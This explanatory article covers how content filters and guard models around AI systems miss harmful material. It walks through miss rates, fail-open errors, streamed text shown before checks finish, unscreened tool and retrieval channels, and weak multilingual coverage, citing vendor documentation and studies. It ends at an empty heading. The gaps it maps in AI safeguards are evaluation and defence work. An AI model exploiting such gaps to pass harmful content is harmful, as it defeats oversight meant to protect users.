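# How imperfect content filters let unscreened material into AI outputs, training data and statistics

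## What is a content filter, and what does it mean for material to slip past one?

A content filter is any automatic step that keeps, removes or blocks text or images according to a content policy, a written statement of what a developer or platform refuses to accept. Typical policies rule out instructions for building weapons, sexual images of children, and abuse aimed at an ethnic or religious group. Developers automate the work because there is too much material to review by hand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes filtering a training set of about 410 million documents for a language model that was small by commercial standards. Nobody can check every decision at that scale, and some are wrong. The filter may pass a harmful item, which is called a miss or false negative, or flag a harmless one, which is called a false alarm or false positive.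 The harmful material that remains after filtering is called the residue.

### Where filters stand

A company that builds a chatbot can use content filters at several stages. Before training, it can filter the web pages it has collected and delete what its policy forbids, so that the model never learns from those pages. Once the chatbot is live, an input filter can check each user's prompt, and an output filter can check each answer before the user sees it. Later, the company can run a filter over its stored logs to produce statistics, such as how many conversations touched on self-harm. This filter labels each conversation for counting but doesn't remove any.

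*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on open AI models, uses "online" for filtering on the live system and "offline" for filtering of training data and logs. Because users have to wait for an online filter, a developer may choose a small, fast model for it and a larger, slower one for offline filtering, so one company's filters can classify the same sentence differently. Filters can also run in sequence. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an output filter that runs behind an input filter, so if a harmful request gets past the input filter, the output filter still checks the answer.

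### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters are rule-based, meaning they apply fixed criteria such as a blocklist. The makers of C4, a large collection of English web text for training language models, deleted every document that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, whatever the rest of the page was about. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the collection with and without this step. The blocklist reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. This removed about 8% of the documents but about 21% of the words, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual in content. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

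Matching images against known files is also a fixed rule. The filter computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each image and looks it up in a database of fingerprints from images that people have already identified as illegal. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way for child sexual abuse material. The filter blocks an image only if its fingerprint is in the database, so a new or AI-generated image passes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists this gap among the shortcomings of current tools.

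Developers train a learned classifier on labelled examples instead of giving it a list. The classifier then scores each new item by how likely it is to break the policy. The developers pick a threshold, and the system treats everything above it as harmful. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built to find text on dangerous biology splits a long document into chunks, scores each chunk, and flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Their pipeline removed 4.96% of the documents in the last phase of training when the threshold was 0.0105, and 2.02% of the same documents when the same classifier's threshold was 0.5.

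A guard model is a learned classifier too, specifically a language model trained to detect unsafe prompts and responses. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for instance, labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and assigns unsafe text a category of harm from a list of fourteen. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context, and whoever deploys it has to decide whether to treat those as safe or unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) counted them as unsafe in its main analysis. Users of guard models often can't set the threshold themselves. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many commercial guards output no score at all, and that nobody has clearly shown the probabilities inside the open ones to be reliable estimates of harm.

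Every content filter classifies material in units, and the choice of unit affects what it lets through and what it removes. A filter that classifies whole documents lets through fragments of unwanted text and discards acceptable text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared classifying whole documents with classifying single tokens (words or pieces of words), using medical text as a stand-in for content a developer might want to keep out. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about 23% contained no medical tokens. At least 59% of the collection therefore held some medical text and would have passed a document filter, though the amount was often tiny and some of it may be the token classifier's mistakes. Only half of the tokens in the documents marked as medical were medical.

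### Never examined, or examined and passed

Material gets past a filter in two ways. In an ordinary miss, the filter examines an item of the kind it was built to catch and returns the wrong verdict, as when an English hate-speech classifier scores an insult too low. In a coverage gap, the filter never examines the material or was not built to detect that kind of harm. The same classifier would not catch an insult inside an image, which it does not examine, or a page that reveals someone's home address, which it was not built to detect.

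Data from Stranisci and colleagues show both coverage gaps and misses. They ran three guard models over 257,210 sentences from the web that had passed four filters, two word lists and two classifiers, all aimed at hateful, toxic or sexual language. Of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, 68.6% fell under intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. Another guard model, MD-Judge, placed 2,948 sentences under toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, an area that three of the filters do target. If those labels are correct, these sentences are misses. A developer can catch some misses by lowering a filter's threshold, though this also produces more false alarms, but no change to the threshold will make a filter cover a kind of material it wasn't built to detect.

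The line between screened and unscreened material is less clear when filters run in sequence, because a document can pass one filter and never reach the next. O'Brien and colleagues ran a blocklist of 6,178 terms before their classifier to save computing time. The blocklist alone cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so the classifier never examined them. On test data, the blocklist flagged about 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, so it probably missed little in this case, but the remaining 2% would bypass the classifier however good it was.

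### A million documents

Suppose a developer filters 1,000,000 documents, 1% of which are actually harmful. This percentage is the prevalence. The filter flags 90% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and removed | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

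The filter removes 28,800 documents, of which only 9,000 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is about 31%. The filter wrongly removes only one harmless document in fifty, but harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so more than two thirds of what it removes is harmless. Of the 971,200 documents that remain, 1,000 are harmful, or about 0.10%.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. The residue's share of everything that passes is then

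**p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

The numerator, p(1 − r), is the harmful material that got through, which is the prevalence times the fraction missed. The denominator adds (1 − p)(1 − f), the harmless material that the filter correctly passed, to give everything that passed. When harm is rare and false alarms are few, the denominator is close to 1, so the residue's share is close to p(1 − r) and depends almost entirely on recall and prevalence. Raising recall from 90% to 95% halves the residue, to 500 documents. If 10% of the documents had been harmful, the filter with 90% recall would have left 10,000 harmful ones, about 1.1% of what remained. Doubling the false alarm rate to 4% removes another 19,800 harmless documents but raises the residue's share only slightly, because there is a little less harmless text to dilute it.

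Recall and false alarms usually move together, because one threshold sets both. *ExpGuard* (2026), a test of guard models on financial, medical and legal text, reports that NVIDIA's guard model Aegis-Guard-D caught 43.5% of harmful prompts with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, and 75.4% at a 5% rate. If those rates held for the million documents, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% would catch 3,190 more harmful documents and flag 39,600 more harmless ones, about twelve for each extra catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It looks absurd for mild profanity, but many developers would accept it to catch instructions that could help someone make a pathogen.

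A filter's precision depends on how much of the material it screens is harmful, so a figure measured on one collection may not hold for another. The smaller input guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* has a recall of 90.5%, a false alarm rate of 4.3% and a precision of 91.8% on benchmarks. Its recall is almost the same as that of the filter above and its false alarm rate is twice as high, yet its precision is nearly three times as high. The difference comes from the mix of test prompts, as the three benchmark figures are consistent with roughly a third of the prompts being harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same guard would have a precision of about 18%.

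Recall is defined independently of prevalence, but it is an average over the kinds of harm in the test. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured how often filters detect harmful prompts in eleven categories. OpenAI's omni-moderation filter caught 95% in its best category and 38% in its worst. The margins of error are at most about ten points either way, so the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, caught between 85% and 100% in every category. A single value of r can therefore hide a category in which the filter misses most of the harm, and a collection with a large share of that category will retain more harmful material than the formula predicts from the average.

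### Who decides what is harmful

The figures in the million-document case depend on each document being simply harmful or harmless. In practice, what counts as harmful depends on a written policy, and policies differ. Kang and colleagues drew more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. They note that one heading, such as a privacy violation, can mean different things on a social network and in a personnel department. When they tested 19 guard models against these rules, Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 75.9% of the unsafe examples on cybersecurity but under 4% of those that broke rules from the EU's data protection law or its AI Act. This is partly plain failure, but Meta also trained the model on a different list of harms, and a filter that follows one policy faithfully will score poorly under another. The C4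 blocklist is a stranger mismatch, since according to Dodge and colleagues it was originally meant to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggested completions.

Researchers check a filter against human reference labels, which are raters' verdicts on a sample of items, but raters disagree even when the policy is settled. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences, and the students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Because both wanted to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, moderate at best.

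The students would also have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This figure does not measure the rate of false alarms across the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and they asked the students to weigh the downsides of removing the text against those of keeping it, rather than whether it was toxic. Still, two careful readers differed on 15% of these sentences, while the prevalence of harmful items in the worked case is 1%. When harm is that rare, mistakes in the reference labels can outnumber the harmful items, and those mistakes carry over into the measured recall and precision.

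### Where the residue ends up

Material that a filter misses can end up in outputs, training data or statistics, depending on where the filter is used. On a live system, a harmful prompt reaches the model or a harmful answer reaches the user, and the company has no record of the failure unless a later check or a complaint reveals it. When a filter screens training data, the model learns from the harmful documents it misses, which in the worked case would be 1,000 among 970,200 harmless ones. When a company measures harm by running a filter over its logs, it counts missed conversations as harmless and false alarms as harmful. With the filter in the worked case, this method would give a figure of 2.9% harmful content when the true figure is 1%.

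## How does material go through without ever being judged?

A filter's recall on a benchmark describes only text that the filter examines. In a working system, some text never reaches the filter because of how engineers connected the filter to the model, and a more accurate classifier can't catch that text. Suppose a chatbot's input filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts it examines, but 5% of harmful prompts never reach it. The filter then catches 85.5% of all harmful prompts (0.95 × 0.90). Even a perfect classifier in the same position would catch only 95%.

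Whether anyone finds out that material went unjudged depends on what the system logs. Some of these gaps produce an error message, while others leave no record or a verdict of "safe" that covers less text than it seems to.

### Long inputs and divided text

A learned classifier can process only so many tokens at once. If the limit is 512 and a developer submits a document of 5,120 tokens, the software may drop the excess, so the verdict is based on only the first tenth. The log still records one document and one verdict. Unless the developer also recorded how much text the classifier received, nobody can later tell that the rest went unexamined. A service that rejects over-long input at least alerts the developer to the problem.

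Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters on the OpenAI models sold through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It gives no maximum prompt length and does not explain what happens to a prompt that is too long for the classifiers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, calls its filters guardrails. Its guide *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* explains how to check text in a separate call that runs the filter without the model. The filter checks only the text that the developer's code sends it, so any passage the code leaves out is never judged.

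A filter that checks a long text in pieces can miss harm that comes only from their combination. A web page might give a woman's full name in its opening paragraph and describe her house at the end. Neither passage reveals much alone, but a stranger could use the two together to find her. A classifier that scores each chunk separately, as O'Brien and colleagues' does, flags the page only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself. If none does, the log will accurately record that every piece was checked and found safe, but it will be misleading because the filter never judged the page as a whole.

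A conversation can also go unjudged when a filter checks only one message at a time. According to Microsoft's October 2024 documentation, *Content filtering*, the Azure filter looked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the latest user message. Someone in distress might describe their situation over six messages and end with "would anyone even notice?" The filter would check each message separately but never the whole conversation, which the model responds to. The surrounding messages probably matter, since Kang and colleagues found guard models more reliable on whole conversations than on single requests.

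### Text shown before the check ends

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still producing it, so the output filter has to work on an unfinished answer. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to do this. By default, the service holds back a chunk of text, runs the filter on it, and releases it if it passes. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends every token to the user immediately and runs the filter alongside. The stream stops when the filter signals a violation, but Microsoft guarantees that signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The user may already have read those characters, which amount to roughly 170 words of English.

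Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The notice that stops the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, which the service has already sent, as is always the case for such notices in this mode. Microsoft recommends that developers then remove the text from the screen.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice. In the default mode, the guardrail scans each chunk before the user receives it. In the asynchronous mode, users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes and the guardrail blocks later chunks. The page gives no limit comparable to Microsoft's 1,000 characters. AWS also warns that guardrails cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, so a name or email address that the default mode would have hidden can appear in full.

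Developers accept this because checking takes time. Microsoft estimates that each point where a guardrail checks text adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Microsoft at first offered asynchronous filtering only to customers who had applied and been approved (Microsoft, 2023), but now offers it to all customers.

Text that appears on screen before the filter has checked it is one of the better documented gaps. Microsoft's asynchronous stream includes a running figure, "check_offset", that shows how far the filter has got. A developer who stores this figure with the time can work out how much unchecked text was on the screen. A log that keeps only final verdicts shows the answer as blocked, even if the user had already seen some of it.

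The default mode checks text before displaying it, but still checks it in pieces. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* documents gateway software that passes requests between an application and a model. In one example, the gateway collects 50 tokens of the answer (two or three sentences), sends them to the AWS guardrail, and then collects more. Unless the guardrail also receives the earlier text, an answer that becomes harmful only over several paragraphs can pass one batch at a time.

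### Requests that finish without the filter

Filters sometimes crash or respond too slowly, and engineers have to choose in advance what happens then. A system that "fails closed" withholds the answer, so the chatbot goes down whenever the filter does, while one that "fails open" delivers the answer unchecked.

If Azure's content filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code, 200, and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, and an application that doesn't will handle the unfiltered answer like any other. Microsoft states that it does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, so a developer who wants to screen the unfiltered answers later needs to keep copies. The AWS page on streaming does not cover what happens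 when a scan fails.

A user's post in Microsoft's *content filter* forum includes a real response of this kind, from January 2025. The user had found that the filter didn't recognise a Cantonese term for cutting one's wrists and had added the term to a custom blocklist. The list blocked prompts containing the term, but when the model used it in an answer, wrongly explaining it as clapping, the answer came back along with the error message. The post's title calls the error constant, so this was apparently not a brief outage.

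The error was also easy to overlook. It appeared in a field named "content_filter_result", while a second field, "content_filter_results", was present but empty. Microsoft tells developers in its current overview to check the second field, and a program that checked only that field would have missed the error. One user's post can't show how common such failures are, and Microsoft's overview gives no figure.

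If a filter fails to run only rarely and at random, the failures matter little. A filter with 90% recall misses 1,000 of every 10,000 harmful items, and if it also fails to run on one request in 200, the total rises to 1,045. The risk is greater when failures cluster, which can happen because the filter is slowest when traffic is heaviest or because one application's settings trigger the error every time.

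### Material that nobody routed to the filter

A filter checks only the channels that engineers have connected to it. Microsoft's content filter does not cover prompts and outputs processed by audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If an application passes Whisper's transcript to a chat model, the chat model's input filter checks it, but if the application only stores or displays the transcript, Microsoft's filter never does.

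Text from retrieved web pages can get through only partly screened. A chatbot that searches the web copies the text of the pages into its prompt. In its October 2024 documentation, Microsoft asks developers to mark this text as a document and offers an optional check for "indirect attacks", which are instructions to the model hidden in the page. The documentation does not list hate, violence or self-harm among the checks on marked documents. The output filter can still catch abuse that the model repeats from a page, but the page can also influence the answer in ways the filter can't detect.

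More material can go unchecked when a model acts as an agent, calling other software ("tools") such as a database or an email program. Microsoft lets developers check an agent's text at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. They run only if the developer has switched them on and, according to Microsoft, only if the tool supports moderation. They aren't available when a developer uses a model without Microsoft's agent service.

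Assigning a new guardrail can also remove existing checks. An agent inherits its model's guardrail by default, but if a developer assigns the agent its own, that guardrail replaces the model's completely. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks user input and output for violence but does not check tools, so violent material in a tool's response goes unexamined. Because no check ran and nothing failed, there is no verdict or error to log, and a developer can discover the gap only by inspecting the configuration.

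Gateways and cloud services can also let material through unchecked. By default, Kong sends only input to the guardrail, so the model's answers aren't checked there unless someone changes the setting. AWS's *Use your guardrail with inference operations to evaluate user input* explains how to have the guardrail evaluate only selected parts of a prompt. This is sensible when the rest is the developer's own fixed instructions, but it leaves a gap if the rest later includes text from another source.

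A different AWS setting lets harmful material through even though the guardrail has screened it. In "detect" mode, described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the guardrail reports what it finds but takes no action. The harmful text reaches the user, and the verdict appears in the trace, a record returned with the response.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a filter that needs little computing runs on every document, and a second filter that needs more examines only what the first has flagged. This saves a lot of computing. In the collection of a million documents with 10,000 harmful ones, if the first filter flagged 80% of the harmful documents and 5% of the harmless ones, the second would have to examine 57,500 documents, less than 6% of the collection.

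The saving reduces recall. Of the 10,000 harmful documents, the first filter forwards 8,000. If the second filter catches 95% of those, the cascade removes 7,600, and its overall recall is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. The remaining 2,400 consist of 400 that the second filter examined and passed, and 2,000 that never reached it.

| Recall of the cheap filter | Recall of the costly filter on what it receives | Recall of the cascade | Harmful documents left, of 10,000 |
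|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 1,450 |
| 98% | 95% | 93.1% | 690 |

Even a perfect second filter would remove only 400 more harmful documents, bringing the cascade's recall to 80%. Raising the first filter's recall to 90% instead would remove 950 more. Developers therefore usually set the first filter to flag too much rather than too little. Its false alarms take extra computing time, but the second filter can still clear them. The 98% in the last row of the table is approximately the recall of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist.

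The 95% in this calculation has to describe the documents that the second filter actually receives, but developers often have only a figure from a general benchmark. Suppose the second filter catches 90% of all harmful documents when tested alone. Behind a first filter with 80% recall, the cascade could catch anything from 70% to 80%. It catches 80% if the second filter misses only documents that the first had already cleared, and 70% if it misses only documents that the first had flagged. Multiplying the two figures gives 72%, which is correct only if the filters make their mistakes independently. In practice, a document that hides its subject in vague wording is likely to get past both, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 72%.

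An output filter behind an input filter checks the answers to requests that the input filter let through. If the input filter stops 80% of harmful requests and the output filter catches 95% of the harmful answers to the rest, only 1% of the harmful requests succeed. False alarms also add up, since either filter can block a harmless exchange.

The first filter's misses are also hard to see in a cascade's records. A developer who checks a sample of the second filter's log by hand will find a recall of about 95%, but that log doesn't include the 2,000 documents that the first filter cleared.

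### Filters built for something else

A filter can receive the whole text, run without error and still not check for a particular harm. Azure's main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft adds other checks, such as those for personal information and known copyrighted text, but has no category for financial fraud or forged legal evidence. In the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built from written policies, Azure's filter caught 0% of the unsafe examples on finance and 0.3% of those on law. An older text filter from OpenAI caught none in either field. The smaller of two IBM guard models caught 86% of the finance examples and 74% of the law examples, which shows that such examples can be detected.

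But missing categories can't be the whole explanation, because Azure's filter also caught only 11% to 13% of the unsafe social media examples, where hate and violence are central concerns. The test items were also written by language models and may differ from real requests for help with fraud. Still, one would expect near-zero scores on finance and law from a filter with no category for either. Stranisci and colleagues' audit found a similar gap for privacy and intellectual property.

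When a request involves a harm that the filter doesn't cover, the log is misleading. It shows a verdict of "safe" for each of the filter's four categories, and these verdicts may all be correct, but it has no field for the harm in question.

Training data pipelines provide a clearer example, because some of their filters have nothing to do with harm. FineWeb is a large public collection of web text for training language models, and one of its filters keeps pages that a classifier identifies as English. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for the output of crawler traps, which are programs that waste an automated crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of machine-made pages. One of these programs, Nepenthes, generates text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what tended to follow the preceding words in a sample of real prose. The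 text is plausible for a few words at a time but meaningless as a whole.

The researchers scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from a Nepenthes maze. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. That score is reasonable, because the words are English and mostly in English order, and the filter isn't designed to check whether they mean anything.

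The rate of one page in 443 million is so low partly because the two crawls behind those documents had captured only 36 pages from this maze. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FineWeb's pipeline and ran archived pages from the maze through it, 3.0% survived, which is equivalent to about one page in 36. Most of the others failed FineWeb's separate quality filter. The scan covered only pages from a single known maze, so it doesn't show how much output from other traps the collection contains.

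Quality filters also let through faulty text that looks normal. The researchers collected code from a service that deliberately generates faulty programs. They checked 164 samples by hand and found defects in 66.5%. They then ran the service's code through the filtering steps behind StarCoder2, a model for writing code. These steps kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among the hand-checked samples that survived, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the share. The experiment shows that the pipeline checks the form of code and not whether it works, so a record of its decisions would list the faulty programs it kept as having passed every test. It does not show that any such code reached StarCoder2's actual training data.

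## How do the misses of fixed rules differ from those of learned classifiers?

A filter that examines every item can still misjudge some of them. A rule-based filter's mistakes depend on what its list contains, while a learned classifier's depend on its training examples and threshold.

### Mistakes in a list

A word list misses harmful text that contains none of its words, and it flags harmless text that contains one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives two examples from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech filters: "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". The filter flags both sentences if "queer" is on the list and passes both if it isn't. The C4 blocklist deleted pages on medicine and law because they contained listed words.

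A word list makes the same mistakes every time, and anyone who has the list can trace them to an entry or a missing entry. Some can be predicted before the filter runs. Sabadin and colleagues built a filter from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words in more than fifty languages, and tested it on Hindi sentences in Latin letters, which is how many people write Hindi online. HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, so the filter flagged nothing.

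A developer can correct a particular miss by adding a word to the list, as the Azure customer did with the Cantonese term for self-harm, but the filter then also flags harmless uses of that word. Sabadin and colleagues removed some very common words, such as the English "people", from HurtLex before their main test. With those words left in, the filter missed 45.7% of a set of hateful English sentences instead of 60.7%, but it wrongly flagged 70.2% of harmless sentences instead of 52.7%. The longer list was no better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones.

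### Mistakes in a score

A classifier can separate the two "queer" sentences if its training examples included enough of both uses, but often they didn't. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on four learned systems. All four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but they classified only about 18% to 40% of friendly or proud uses of slurs correctly. Sabadin and colleagues, who recount these results, suggest that the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training and few slurs that people used about themselves. This is plausible, although nobody tested it by changing the training data.

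Too little training data makes a classifier bad at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. A classifier can also be poorly calibrated, with scores that are too high or too low for some kinds of text. If it tends to score Portuguese sentences higher than French ones regardless of their content, using one threshold for both languages will cause more false alarms in Portuguese and more missed abuse in French.

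Unlike a list, a classifier produces near misses. If a harmful sentence scores 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, a slightly lower threshold would catch it, or the developer could send everything between 0.4 and 0.6 to human reviewers. Neither step helps with a harmful sentence that scores 0.03. Developers can't easily predict which harmful sentences will score that low, because a classifier has no list of entries to check. A classifier may also learn to associate an ordinary word such as "you" with abuse, and its developers will find out only if they test for it.

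Neither kind of filter can detect some harm if it checks one message at a time. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send this to a 13-year-old, or an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. The words are identical, so a filter that receives only the message has to classify both the same way. More training examples would not help unless they also recorded who was writing to whom.

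### Five filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues compared a word list with four learned systems on the same test sentences. The English sentences came from HateCheck, and those in ten other languages from its successor, Multilingual HateCheck. Native-speaking experts had written or validated them.

The researchers used two groups of sentences. The first contained 882 to 973 harmless sentences per language that resemble hate speech. Some mention a minority group, some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and others contain profanity. The second group contained 138 to 145 sentences per language that are hateful but include no slur, profanity or explicit insult, which the researchers call implicit hate. Both groups are deliberately hard for a filter that relies on vocabulary, so the error rates are much higher than expected on ordinary text.

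The word list was the HurtLex filter. The second system was an open toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. The other three were guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. This PolyGuard is not Kang and colleagues' benchmark of nearly the same name. The researchers counted only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label as a flag. If they had also counted "controversial", the smaller Qwen3Guard model would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages.

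The table gives results for seven of the languages. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless sentences that the system flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate that it missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
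| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
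| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

In English, the word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences but only 39.3% of the hateful ones. Most of the hate it caught contained the name of a group, such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused many of its false alarms. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences because it seldom matched anything, and it missed all of the hateful ones.

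The Hindi row shows why a company should publish both error rates. Four of the five systems had their lowest false alarm rate in Hindi, but they also missed at least as much hate in Hindi as in any other language. If a company published only false alarm rates, Hindi speakers would appear to get the best treatment.

### Coverage and calibration

Sabadin and colleagues ranked the eleven languages by false-alarm rate and by miss rate, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings to see whether languages with many false alarms tend to have few misses. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.91 for the word list, −0.73 for the toxicity classifier and −0.23 for the smaller Qwen3Guard.

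A simple case explains the strong negative figures. Suppose a filter can't tell hateful sentences from harmless ones and flags the same share, s, of both. Then:

**false alarm rate = s, and miss rate = 1 − s**

When a filter's miss rate and false alarm rate always add up to 100%, anything that makes it flag more text in one language raises its false alarm rate there and lowers its miss rate by the same amount. The word list comes close to this case, since its two error rates add up to between 95% and 114% across the eleven languages.

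For a word list, s depends on coverage, the share of a language's vocabulary that is on the list. HurtLex, which was translated semi-automatically from an Italian source, matches far more words in some languages than in others. In English, the filter found listed words in about half of the harmless sentences. In Arabic it found hardly any, so it raised almost no false alarms but gave Arabic speakers no protection from implicit hate.

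The classifier gives every sentence a score, so coverage can't explain its correlation. Here s depends on calibration. The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 41.9% of harmless sentences in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and it missed 54.3% of the hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. The correlation strengthened to −0.88 when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7.

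A developer could even out these differences by setting a separate threshold for each language, but that would not make the classifier much better at recognising hate. A measure called AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, gives the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. The toxicity classifier's AUC ranged from 0.52 in English to 0.64 in Hindi, so no threshold could have separated hateful from harmless sentences well.

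The smaller Qwen3Guard's correlation of −0.23 is too weak to distinguish from chance with only eleven languages. Its false alarm rate varied little, staying between 40% and 50% in every language but Hindi, while its miss rate rose from 15% in English to 72% in Hindi. The model still flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it, and 52% of the harmless uses of slurs, so the lack of a clear correlation doesn't mean that it classified sentences by their meaning.

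PolyGuard made both kinds of error more often in Arabic. It flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest false alarm rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. Changing the threshold for Arabic would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

### What larger models improved

The larger guard models ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones much more reliably than the small one did, but in Arabic and Hindi they were hardly more reliable. The next table compares AUC in those two languages with the average of the other nine. The word list and the human annotators gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so their rows show balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed. For such verdicts, balanced accuracy equals AUC.

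| | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Native speakers judged the Arabic and Hindi sentences about as well as the rest, so those sentences can't simply be harder to judge. Both languages are also among the seventeen PolyGuard was trained on. The toxicity classifier had the best result in Hindi, though it was the weakest of the learned systems overall.

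A list of training languages is a poor guide to where a classifier will fail. The toxicity classifier's documentation lists fourteen languages, including English but not Dutch, Polish or Portuguese, but the classifier's AUC was higher in each of those three (0.59 to 0.63) than in English (0.52). Reading HurtLex's Hindi entries was enough to predict the failure, but Sabadin and colleagues had to run the classifier to find where it was weak.

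Replacing a model can also make some misses more common. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of the implicit hate, compared with 49.7% for the smaller one, but its false alarm rate was lower, at 28.7% compared with 43.4%. The two models had nearly the same AUC, so the larger one mostly flagged less Arabic text, whether hateful or not. A company that upgraded because of the better average would probably let more Arabic hate through. The exact increase is uncertain because all the implicit hate in each language comes from about twenty sentence patterns.

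Even a filter that treated all languages equally would show some difference between them by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test sentences per language, the gap between its best and worst language averaged 9.2 percentage points. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the results among languages and measured the gaps that arose by chance. For implicit hate, the larger Qwen3Guard's gap was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, and PolyGuard's was 39.3, against 12.7. The two models' false alarm rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce.

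### How far the experiment reaches

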